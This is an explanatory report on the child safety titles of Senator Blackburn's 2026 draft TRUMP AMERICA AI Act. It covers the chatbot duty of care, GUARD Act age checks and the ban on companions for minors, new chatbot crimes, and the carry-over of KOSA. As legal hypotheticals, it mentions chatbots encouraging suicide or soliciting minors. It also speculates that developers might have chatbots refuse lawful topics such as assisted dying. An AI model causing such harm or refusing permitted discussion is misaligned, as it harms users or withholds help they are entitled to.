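# Child safety provisions in Senator Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

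## What the draft is and which parts protect children

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed US federal law on artificial intelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released it on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before it is formally introduced in Congress. It has no legal force and no bill number. The draft is 291 pages long, and the law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed. Its popular name comes from the initials of the formal title, which the bill text from Blackburn's office gives as "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ...".

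### Where it came from

The draft is Blackburn's response to President Trump's call for Congress to pass a federal AI law. The law firm Alston & Bird traces it to his executive order of 11 December 2025 on a uniform federal AI policy. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the kind of new duties Blackburn wanted for private companies need an act of Congress. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) says Trump wanted a federal law instead of state regulations.

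Before writing the draft, Blackburn had criticised proposals from Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and others to limit state regulation of AI without a federal law, according to Roll Call. She calls this "AI amnesty". As an alternative, her draft proposes a single federal rulebook that includes protections. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), the press release that came with the text, sorts those protections into "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. The protections for creators are rules on copyright and on digital copies of a person's voice or face. Those for conservatives are audits of AI systems for political bias. Those for communities include reports on AI-related job losses and protection from the electricity costs of data centers.

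### Some legal terms

Blackburn's draft is divided into seventeen titles, and each title into numbered sections. The section numbers follow the title numbers, so section 412 is in Title IV.

Two of the titles that matter for children rest on a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm. A company under this duty breaks the law if it could reasonably have foreseen a harm and did not take reasonable steps against it, but not merely because someone was harmed. Regulators and courts decide how much care is reasonable, which makes the duty flexible but hard to predict.

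The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law against companies that use unfair or deceptive practices. Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can also sue companies on behalf of the state's residents (known as suing as *parens patriae*, "parent of the country"). Private people can sue only where the law gives them a claim.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives online services a strong defense against such claims by shielding them from most liability for what their users post. If a stranger harasses a teenager on a social network, the teenager may have a case against the stranger but usually not against the network.

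*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter but not more lenient, or a ceiling, which stops them from being stricter. Much of the argument over national AI rules is about which one Congress should choose.

The draft itself defines the remaining terms. An *AI chatbot* is software that takes open-ended input and gives adaptive answers that its developer did not fully set in advance. Narrow tools are exempt, probably including an airline's assistant that can only give set kinds of reply about bookings. An *AI companion* is a chatbot that gives human-like responses and that its maker designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. A *covered platform* is a social or user-content platform, online video game, messaging app or video streaming service that minors use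 or are reasonably likely to use. *Age verification* means checking a user's age with evidence, such as an identity document, rather than relying on the user's word alone.

The draft defines a *minor* as a person under 17 in Title IV, which covers platforms, and as a person under 18 in Title V, which covers chatbots. A 17-year-old would therefore count as an adult on a social network but as a child when using an AI companion. Nothing in the draft explains the difference. Most likely, Blackburn took the two titles from separate bills and kept their definitions.

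### The five titles

Blackburn's office lists the contents of five titles under "Protecting Children". This is what each would do, and when.

| Title | What it would do | Start, counted from enactment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers of AI chatbots would owe their users a duty of care. | 180 days |
| III, Sunset Section 230 Act | Congress would repeal Section 230. | 2 years |
| IV, Kids Online Safety Act | Covered platforms would have to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors under 17, offer protective settings and parental tools, and let users turn off rankings that draw on their personal data. | 18 months for the main part, 1 year for the rules on algorithms |
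| V, GUARD Act | Chatbot companies would have to verify the age of every user and keep people under 18 away from AI companions. | 180 days |
| VII, AI LEAD Act | Injured people and attorneys general could sue AI developers much as they can sue the maker of a defective product. | 180 days |

Four of the five titles carry the names of existing bills. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act in December 2025. The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, is Blackburn's earlier bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The AI LEAD Act is a product liability bill for AI systems. Combining the bills left some inconsistencies. Title IV, for example, takes its definition of location data from a provision "added by section 431(a)", but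 section 431 of this draft instead defines terms for the algorithm rules. The reference appears to be left over from an earlier bill with different numbering.

Much of the "children's pillar" would also apply to adults. Only Titles IV and V are chiefly about protecting minors. Title I covers chatbot users of any age, the repeal of Section 230 would change the law for every online service and user, and an adult or a business could sue under Title VII. Even within Title IV, everyone would have the right to switch off personalized rankings. Blackburn can fairly say that all of this would help children, but a member of Congress who voted for the pillar would also be voting for a good deal of general technology law.

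The press release and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a four-page summary with an entry for each title, both describe Title I as a duty of care on "AI developers", but Section 101 applies only to developers of AI chatbots. A company that makes an AI image generator with no conversational features, or a system for screening job applicants, may well be outside it. The summary's entry for Title V is one sentence about "requirements" for chatbot and companion services "to protect kids". It doesn't mention age verification or the ban on companions for minors, which are the most far-reaching provisions in the title.

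### The order in which the rules would start

Under Section 1703, any provision without its own start date takes effect 180 days after enactment. This applies to Titles I, V and VII. If a president signed the text on 1 July 2027, the chatbot rules and the new product liability claims would begin on 28 December 2027, the algorithm rules on 1 July 2028, KOSA's main part on 1 January 2029, and the repeal of Section 230 on 1 July 2029.

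Chatbot developers might also have to comply before the FTC has explained what their duty involves. Title I tells the FTC to write rules on the minimum safeguards a developer must have, but sets no deadline for them. The duty would begin at 180 days, and the FTC could easily take longer, since that is quick for a federal rule. KOSA does set a deadline, giving the FTC 18 months to publish guidance on, among other things, when a platform should be taken to know that a user is a minor. But the platforms' duties also begin at 18 months, so the guidance could arrive on the day they take effect.

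Because the draft's change to Section 230 takes effect later, covered platforms would have KOSA's duties for six months while Section 230 still protected them from suits over user posts.

### What changed after December 2025

Three months earlier, on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, Blackburn had published a summary of the proposal without bill text. Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced the summary. Much of the children's part is the same in the summary and the draft, including the wording on parental tools and market research, but three things differ.

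The December version would have required AI platforms to carry out regular risk assessments of how their algorithms, techniques for holding users' attention and handling of data contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. Title I of the March text has no such requirement. The FTC might be able to restore it through its rules on minimum safeguards, but it would not have to. Without the requirement, a breach of the duty of care would be harder to prove, because a company that has to write down its foreseeable risks cannot easily claim later that it did not foresee them.

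Blackburn's proposal for Section 230, by contrast, became stronger. In December she proposed to reform the law by encouraging filtering and blocking technology and requiring online services to tell users that parental controls are available. In March she proposed to repeal it outright. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) described this as going a step further than the earlier version, which understates the change, because a notice about parental controls would have left the liability shield in place.

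The third change is the removal of a ban on "systemically important platforms" spreading sexual material harmful to minors. The December summary included the ban, but the March release does not list it, and none of the seventeen titles is devoted to it. Title V contains a related criminal offense, but it covers chatbots that solicit or encourage minors to take part in sexual conduct, not the material large platforms distribute.

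The March release also listed two provisions under children that the December release had not mentioned: the right to sue AI developers over defective products and the option to switch to an algorithm that does not use personal data. Together, the revisions moved the proposal away from assigning companies specific tasks and toward lawsuits after harm occurs.

### Status in December 2026

In the December release, Blackburn said she looked forward to introducing the act "in the new year", but there is no sign that she has. The spaces for the bill number and committee are blank on the draft's first page, although it includes the standard wording that "Mrs. Blackburn introduced" the bill and the Senate referred it to a committee. Blackburn's is the only name on it. On 22 April 2026, her office still called it a discussion draft in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), a release about its growing support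 among conservative leaders and advocacy groups. Those supporters are not cosponsors, who are members of Congress who sign on to an introduced bill. As of early December 2026, the draft seems to have no number, committee or cosponsors.

This version has little time left because Blackburn drafted it for the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, and even an introduced bill lapses if it has not passed by then. In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections was a modest one on consumers' electricity costs. Senate negotiators meanwhile had an AI draft that would also put a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

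The larger difficulty is that Blackburn is leaving the Senate. She won the November 2026 election for governor of Tennessee (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). Her inauguration is on 16 January 2027, and Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*, expects her to resign her seat moments before it. That would leave her about two weeks in the new Congress. She could introduce the act in that time but could not stay to argue for it in committee or negotiate amendments.

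Tennessee's governor fills a vacant Senate seat by appointment, and the appointee would serve until the November 2028 election. Depending on when Blackburn resigns, the choice falls to the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, or to Blackburn herself. *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate* (Rau, 2026) reports that she wants to make the choice. John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that Blackburn would probably look for someone loyal who shares her ideology. Such a person might well take up the draft, but a newly appointed senator would have less influence over a 291-page bill than Blackburn had after years of work on children's online safety. The individual parts look more likely to survive than the whole draft, because KOSA still has Blumenthal's support and the GUARD Act still has Hawley's, and either could go forward without the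 other sixteen titles.

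## Rules for AI chatbots and companions

The draft regulates chatbots in two places. Title I sets a general standard and leaves the details to the FTC, while Title V, the GUARD Act, sets detailed rules and creates two federal crimes.

### The duty of care in Title I

Section 101, the only section in Title I, applies the duty of care to the design, development and operation of chatbots. In the text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the duty covers a harm to users only if a "reasonable and prudent person" would agree that the developer could reasonably have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development and operation contributed to it.

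A chatbot might give a user with an eating disorder a plan for eating dangerously little. The developer could probably have foreseen this, since many people ask chatbots about dieting and some of them have eating disorders. If the developer had also trained the chatbot to go along with whatever users want, the chatbot's design would have contributed to the harm. A court would then ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, for example by testing the chatbot's responses to such requests before release. Section 101 would not apply if the user had got the plan from a friend and only mentioned it to the chatbot afterwards, because the chatbot would not have contributed to the harm.

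Under Section 101, a contributing factor need not be the main cause of the harm. This standard looks easier to satisfy than the one in ordinary negligence cases, where courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The difference matters most for suicide and self-harm, where several causes often act together. Because the section says "design, development, and operation", a developer's lawyers could argue that all three must have contributed. A court would probably reject this argument, because under that reading the developer of a dangerously designed chatbot would escape the duty if its day-to-day operation was faultless.

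Title I doesn't define "harm", so section 101 could cover money that a user lost by following a chatbot's bad advice. The platform duty in Title IV, by contrast, lists particular harms, such as mental health disorders and severe harassment. Section 101 does not cover harm to people who don't use the chatbot. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to attack a classmate, the duty would not cover the classmate unless he or she also used it.

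The draft also does not define "developer" for this title. Many companion apps run on a language model that another company built. The draft defines a chatbot as a service or software application, so the app's maker appears to be the developer. It is unclear whether the model's maker is also a developer, and a good deal of money could depend on the answer.

The FTC would have to fill some of these gaps by writing rules on "minimum reasonable safeguards". The law firm Fox Rothschild calls the duty vague but thinks the FTC's rules would mitigate the problem. But Section 101 gives the FTC no list of safeguards to consider, so the rules could require anything from a crisis-line message to months of testing before release. The safeguards are also only a minimum, and nothing in the section protects a company that has adopted all of them from a claim that reasonable care required more.

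Section 101 has no age limit, so it protects all users. Duball's article for an association of privacy professionals, *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, describes it as a duty toward children under 17, but that age limit appears in the draft's separate rules for platforms. Blackburn's press release correctly refers to "users".

A user's age would still affect how much care is reasonable, because a developer can foresee harms to a 13-year-old that it would not expect for an adult. Developers can now often say they did not know a user's age. Title V would remove that excuse by requiring companies to check users' ages.

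### Which companies and products Title V covers

Title V applies to any person who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to individuals in the United States. It uses its own definition of a covered company, which has no size threshold. Under the draft's general definition, the FTC would set a threshold, such as $500 million in annual revenue or the data of a million people. A student who put a free chatbot online would have the same obligations under Title V as the largest AI company, and it seems that an employer that ran one only for its staff would too.

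The range of products covered is just as wide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that Hawley's original GUARD Act could have applied to nearly every AI-powered chatbot or search tool. Title V of Blackburn's draft defines a chatbot the same way, so it could apply just as broadly. For example, search engines that write their own answers and coding assistants both accept open-ended questions and give replies that aren't fixed in advance.

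To qualify for the exemption for narrow tools, a product must meet two conditions. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", a phrase the draft doesn't explain, and it must be unable to respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. Many companies build their customer-service tools on general language models and then instruct them to stay on the subject. If a customer can get such a tool to discuss films, the company may have trouble showing that it meets the second condition.

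### Accounts and age checks

Everyone who used a chatbot would need an account, which would end the anonymous use that some services now allow. Companies would have to freeze all existing accounts on the day Title V took effect, and users would have to provide verifiable age information to unfreeze them. New users would go through the same check when they signed up. The company would then classify each person as a minor or an adult.

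The draft applies the age checks to every account, whereas Duball describes them as applying to minors' accounts. Checking only minors' accounts could hardly work, since a company cannot tell which users are minors until it has checked them all.

A government-issued identity document would be enough. A company could also use another "commercially reasonable" method if it could reliably and accurately determine whether someone was an adult and keep minors away from companions. The draft does not name any such method. It does exclude some easy ones:

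- Users cannot simply type a birth date or confirm that they are not minors.
- A company cannot treat someone as an adult because he or she shares an internet address or a device with a verified adult. This stops a child from getting through on a parent's laptop.

The draft also requires each user to go through "each" age verification measure that the company uses. Read literally, this would prevent a company from estimating age from a photograph and asking for identity documents only when the estimate was close to 18. A company that used both methods would have to apply both to everybody. Most companies would then probably choose one method, and identity documents are the only one that the draft expressly approves.

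Companies would also have to recheck accounts "periodically". The draft sets no interval, but it lets the US Attorney General write regulations, which could set one. A company could hire an outside firm to do the checks but would remain liable for mistakes.

Under the draft, companies may collect only the minimum information they need to verify age or comply with the title. They must encrypt it when they transmit it and protect it from unauthorized access, and they may not sell it or share it with "any other entity". The ban on sharing is hard to reconcile with the permission to hire an outside firm. Presumably the firm would collect the documents directly from users, so the chatbot company would have nothing to share, but this is not stated in the text.

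The draft lets a company keep age data for as long as is reasonably necessary to verify age or to maintain compliance. The second purpose weakens the time limit on storage. Since compliance includes periodic rechecks, a company could argue that it needs the data until the next one. It might also want to keep proof that it had checked a user properly, in case an attorney general sued.

### What a minor could still use

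Under section 504, if the age check determines that someone is a minor, the company must not let that person use any AI companion it offers. This is the only restriction that follows from being classified as a minor, so nothing in Title V stops the company from offering the same person an ordinary chatbot. A company that offers a general assistant would have to verify a 14-year-old's age but could then let the child keep using it.

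Minors could have trouble passing the age check. Many 14-year-olds have no government-issued identification, and a frozen account stays frozen until its user supplies verifiable age data. A company that accepted only identity documents would shut many minors out of products that the draft allows them to use. To keep these users, the company would need another method that met the draft's reliability standard, perhaps estimating age from a photograph. Some companies may decide that keeping them is not worth the expense.

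Section 504 has no exception for parental consent, so a parent could not approve a companion for a 17-year-old, even on a therapist's advice. The ban depends on what the age check finds, which gives companies some protection. If a 15-year-old fooled a sound check and the company classified her as an adult, the company would not have violated section 504. If the check was poor, the company could still have violated section 503.

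### Three products under the companion definition

The draft bill defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, therapy or "interpersonal or emotional interaction". Almost every modern chatbot meets the first condition, so whether one counts as a companion depends almost entirely on what its maker designed it to do, not on how users feel about it.

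An app in which users talk to fictional characters who remember them and develop a relationship with them over weeks is a companion on any reading of the definition, and minors could not use it. An adventure game in which an AI speaks for the innkeeper and the villain is a harder case. The definition probably covers the game too, because conversation between characters is a simulation of "interpersonal" interaction and the game plainly facilitates it, even though nobody designed it to provide friendship and few people would call it a companion.

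Suppose a 16-year-old who uses an assistant for schoolwork starts telling it every night about a painful breakup. If its maker designed it for general tasks, her using it for comfort does not make it a companion. But makers also decide how warm an assistant sounds, whether it remembers personal details and whether it asks how the user is feeling. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), describes companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Many general assistants do all of this at times. An attorney general could use a company's internal documents about making its assistant more supportive as evidence that it designed the assistant to facilitate emotional interaction.

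A cautious company could give minors a separate version without the memory and personal questions. Title V seems to allow this, because section 504 bars minors only from companions, not from the company's other products.

A homework tutor that could discuss only algebra might not count as a chatbot, because the draft exempts narrow tools. One that covered every school subject probably would. Its maker would have to check ages and show the notices, but minors could use it, because explaining fractions in a friendly tone does not simulate friendship. ITIF argues that many companions can benefit minors as personalized tutors, coaches or therapists. This objection is weaker for tutors, because most can work without being companions. It is stronger for a coach that helps a shy teenager practice conversation, where simulated interpersonal interaction is the whole purpose, and strongest for therapy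 chatbots, which the definition of a companion explicitly includes.

The role-play app and the ordinary tutor are fairly easy to classify, but the general assistant is not. A mistake about the assistant would also be more serious, because a company that wrongly treated it as permitted would have let every minor among its users talk to a prohibited product.

### Notices to users

Title V requires chatbots to clearly disclose to users of all ages that they are AI systems and not human beings. The disclosure must appear at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

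Companies must also program their chatbots not to "claim to be a human being or otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks. It is not clear whether "when asked" applies to the whole rule or only to its second half. If only to the second half, a chatbot playing a sea captain in an app for adults could never say he was a man, even to a user who knew he was software. The narrower reading, that a chatbot must answer honestly when someone asks, seems more sensible.

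A chatbot may not represent itself, directly or indirectly, as a licensed professional such as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Whatever topics it covers, it must also tell users, at the start and at "reasonably regular intervals", that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional for such advice.

The rule fits badly with the definition of a companion, which includes chatbots for therapeutic communication. Adults could still use these chatbots, but each one would have to tell its users that it does not provide psychological services. After giving that notice, it could still talk someone through a panic attack. Title V restricts what a chatbot may call itself much more than what it may discuss with an adult.

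### Two new federal crimes

Section 502 would add two offenses to the federal criminal code. Both would apply to anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it is dangerous in a specified way. The maximum penalty would be a fine of $100,000 per offense, with no prison term. A company that broke the rules on accounts, notices or companions would instead face civil penalties.

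The draft does not define recklessness, but in criminal law a reckless person is usually one who knows of a serious risk and ignores it without good reason. Under this standard, prosecutors would not have to show that a company wanted its chatbot to do harm or was certain that it would. Evidence that staff had warned of the problem and managers had released the product anyway might be enough to prove recklessness.

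One offense covers chatbots that pose "a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing" minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to create or send images of it. No minor has to have been harmed, or even to have used the chatbot. Almost any general chatbot poses some risk of this, because determined users can often get around its restrictions, and developers know this from their own tests. A court would probably look for a substantial risk, but the text does not include the word "substantial". A developer that tested carefully and recorded the results could even be easier to prosecute than one that did not test. Because the offense also covers design and development, it could in principle apply to a chatbot that was never released.

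The other offense concerns a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury without suicidal intent, or imminent physical or sexual violence. The chatbot must actually do one of these things; a risk that it might is not enough. Although the title is meant to protect children, this offense also covers what chatbots tell adults.

That extension to adults is easy to defend for most conversations, since a chatbot that urges a 40-year-old to kill himself is as dangerous as one that urges a teenager to. It is harder to defend in some other cases. A chatbot that spoke favorably of assisted dying to a terminally ill adult could arguably "promote" suicide. Because the draft refers to physical violence without the word "unlawful", it could also cover advice on hitting back at an attacker. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring such cases, but a developer's lawyers might still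 recommend that its chatbot refuse to discuss either subject.

### The GUARD Act's progress in Congress

Hawley's bill, S. 3062, dates from 28 October 2025. It has nineteen cosponsors, thirteen Democrats and six Republicans, including Blackburn. *Four Cheers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), traces the language of Title V to this bill. Blackburn left out Hawley's opening findings and moved the chatbot definition to the front of her draft, but the obligations, crimes and penalties are the same.

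On 30 April 2026, six weeks after Blackburn released her draft, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version of the GUARD Act, which Senator Hawley had proposed in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The vote was 22 to 0, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*, and Hawley said the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Hawley's office said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves at the direction of chatbots watched the committee approve it.

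Hawley called his approach "very modest" and said he had at times thought the bill should have been broader (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*). Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day.

The committee formally sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May. In late June, ITIF wrote that the bill was still awaiting a vote, and there is no sign of one since. Over the summer, a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* said these would probably clash with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless".

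By November, senators who wanted to pass online safety legislation before the session ended were looking to the annual defense policy bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that Hawley and Durbin got a measure into the Senate's version that would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms. That measure is separate from the GUARD Act and would not regulate companions. If the GUARD Act lapses with this Congress in January, Hawley will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, a cosponsor who retires that month.

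Blackburn told The Daily Signal that she will accept changes to the AI framework but will not compromise on the GUARD Act or the Senate version of KOSA. Her published draft still contains the October 2025 wording.

### How the committee's version differs from Title V

The revised text in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) keeps the ban on AI companions for people under 18 but changes most of the rules around it.

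| | Title V of Blackburn's draft | GUARD Act as the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory accounts and age checks | For every chatbot | For AI companions only |
| Evidence of age | A government identity document, or another method that is reliable and accurate | Also age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store, if it gives "reasonable certainty" |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
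| Sexual conduct offense | The chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | The chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or describes, simulates or shows it to them erotically |
| Suicide and violence offense | Users of any age | Minors only, with homicide added |
| Maximum fine per offense | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The narrower age checks are the largest change. Title V would require an adult to prove her age before asking a chatbot about tax forms, while the committee's version would require this only if the chatbot was a companion. The committee's version would also let companies accept age information that a phone's operating system already holds, and they would no longer have to put every user through every age-check method they use. It appears to exclude internal tools for employees, since it covers only chatbots made publicly available to consumers.

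The criminal offenses are also narrower, though the fines are higher. A person must now make a chatbot publicly available to commit one, not just design it. The violence offense requires the chatbot to solicit, induce or coerce a minor, so merely "promoting" something is not enough. The violence must also be unlawful. The Attorney General could no longer write regulations that create new requirements. One rule is stricter because it would bar companies from hiring age-checking firms with close ties to certain foreign adversaries, including China.

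The committee also rewrote the definition of a companion. A chatbot now counts if it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and does at least one of the following:

- It persistently responds in ways that suggest affection for or attachment to the user, or it engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures by the user.
- It has a persistent identity or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

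The role-play app is still a companion under this wording. EFF's example of a persistent AI storyteller that a parent on military deployment sets up for a young child probably is too. A museum chatbot that answers pupils' questions in the voice of Abraham Lincoln is likely outside the new definition, because it has a character but no continuing relationship with the pupil. Title V might well have covered it as simulated interpersonal interaction. The homework tutor benefits most from the changes. It would need no accounts or age checks, only notices about professional advice at the start of a conversation and at intervals.

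The revised definition may be wider than Title V's for general assistants because it drops the word "designed", which gave the maker its best defense. When the 16-year-old describes her breakup, she is making an emotional disclosure, and an assistant that replies with sympathy is at least arguably simulating an emotional interaction. EFF worries that the same reasoning could apply to a customer-service chatbot that tries to empathize. That seems less likely, since a brief apology for a late parcel is hardly an emotional interaction and many such tools fall under the exemption for narrow ones. The concern is much more serious for assistants that people consult about anything.

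Title V requires every chatbot company to check users' ages, so the definition determines only which products minors can't use. In the committee's version, it also determines whether a company must check ages at all. A company unsure whether the definition covers its assistant could verify every user's age, make the assistant less personal, or risk a $250,000 penalty for each violation. EFF expects some developers, especially small ones, to block younger users entirely.

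ITIF describes the bill as a ban to keep children "off chatbots entirely", while Hawley says companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. The bill's text supports Hawley, because the ban covers only companions. ITIF's description would be nearly accurate only if courts treated the main general assistants as companions, or if the makers of those assistants feared that courts would and barred minors from using them.

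## How the draft carries over the Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) became Title IV of Blackburn's draft. It had been before Congress for four years by then, whereas the GUARD Act, which she also included, had been introduced less than five months earlier. Compromises made during those four years explain much of KOSA's wording.

### From the first bill to the Senate vote of 2024

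Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal introduced KOSA in February 2022, after leading hearings on Facebook's internal research into how Instagram affected teenagers. The first version would have made platforms responsible for protecting minors from both the platforms' content and their design. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that platforms would remove lawful posts, such as those about sexuality, to avoid lawsuits, and that state attorneys general could use the law against content they disliked.

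The two senators made their main concessions in February 2024. They tied the duty of care to a platform's design features, such as autoplay, and removed state attorneys general's power to enforce it. Several large LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition. On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, in a package that included an update to children's privacy law.

The full House never voted on the Kids Online Safety Act. Republican leaders feared that it could infringe free expression online, according to TechYes' *Kids online safety act minors age verification kosa*. In December 2024 Blackburn and Blumenthal tried to win them over with changes worked out with the social network X. One change bars the government from enforcing the duty of care based on users' viewpoints. Another counts depression and anxiety as harms only when the symptoms are clinically diagnosable. Speaker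 Mike Johnson still did not schedule a vote, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

Both changes are in the version that Blackburn introduced as S. 1748 on 14 May 2025, the *Kids Online Safety Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Blumenthal joined her again, and the Senate leaders of both parties, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, also cosponsored the bill. Thune's support mattered most because, as majority leader, he largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor.

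### The House package of 2026

Bloomberg Government's *Revived Online Safety Bill Requires Industry to Protect Minors* (2025) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the House's own version of the bill on 25 November 2025. That version had no duty of care. The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), has a section headed "Preventing harm to minors" where the Senate bill has "Duty of care".

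In March 2026 the committee made this version part of a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It approved the package 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a new text, announced in June (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). To win support from both parties, House leaders changed or removed the most divisive provisions (IAPP, *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*), and the new text still left out the duty of care.

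The House passed the package on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders had used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* notes that no version of KOSA had passed the House before.

The House's KOSA would require platforms to adopt default safeguards for minors, according to Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The Senate's version also requires safeguards, and the dispute is over whether safeguards are enough. A platform can check whether it has adopted every safeguard on a list. A duty of care also applies to features invented after the law passes, which makes it more useful against new products but makes it harder for a company to be sure it has complied.

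A week before the House passed the KIDS Act, Blumenthal called the revised text "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). After the vote, he and Blackburn called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and sent it to the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee's version still requires "reasonable care" (MediaPost, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*), but it is a substitute that replaced the 2025 text (OurCongress, *Kids Online Safety Act*). Title IV follows the 2025 text, so it may already be out of date in places, as Title V is.

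The House and Senate still had to agree on the duty of care and on how far a federal law should override state laws. Like the GUARD Act, KOSA will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What Blackburn changed

A clause-by-clause comparison of Title IV and S. 1748 shows differences only in numbering, minor wording and the location of one clause. For example, section 102 became section 412, and "this Act" became "this title" or "this subtitle". The rule that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down part of it moved to section 1702, where it covers the whole draft. None of these changes affects what a platform would have to do.

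The copying also explains the faulty reference in Title IV's definition of location data. S. 1748 makes the same error when it refers to its own section 201(a). The reference probably dates from the package that the Senate passed in 2024, whose privacy half amended the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. When KOSA went forward without that half, it lost the definition but kept the reference. Blackburn's draft updates the section number without fixing the reference. A court would probably give "geolocation" its ordinary meaning, so the error has little practical effect.

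The draft's other titles matter much more than any edit to the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) itself. The standalone KOSA bill, S. 1748, left Section 230 in place and did not require age checks. The draft combines the same text with a repeal of Section 230 and mandatory age checks for chatbots.

### Seven harms and the features that contribute to them

Section 412 of Blackburn's draft requires a covered platform to take reasonable care when it creates and implements a design feature, in order to prevent and mitigate seven kinds of harm to minors under 17:

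1. Eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior.
2. Depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and the condition is related to compulsive use.
3. Patterns of use that indicate compulsive use.
4. Physical violence, or online harassment that is severe, pervasive or offensive enough to affect a major life activity.
5. Sexual exploitation and abuse.
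6. The distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol.
7. Financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices.

The test is nearly the same as in Title I. The platform must have been able to foresee the harm, and the design feature must have contributed to it.

The draft defines a design feature as any part of a platform that will encourage minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more there. Examples include endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards and badges for time spent, in-game purchases, filters that alter a person's appearance, and features that use personal data to keep minors engaged.

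Suppose a 14-year-old girl with an eating disorder sees a video that praises starvation. Section 412 doesn't make the platform responsible for the video itself, which is not a design feature. It does cover the system that recommended the video because she had lingered over dieting videos, and the autoplay that started it without a tap. The FTC could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care with both features, for example by testing what its system recommends to girls who watch dieting videos. Section 412 would not require the platform to stop her from searching for the video herself, or from finding information about preventing or treating eating disorders.

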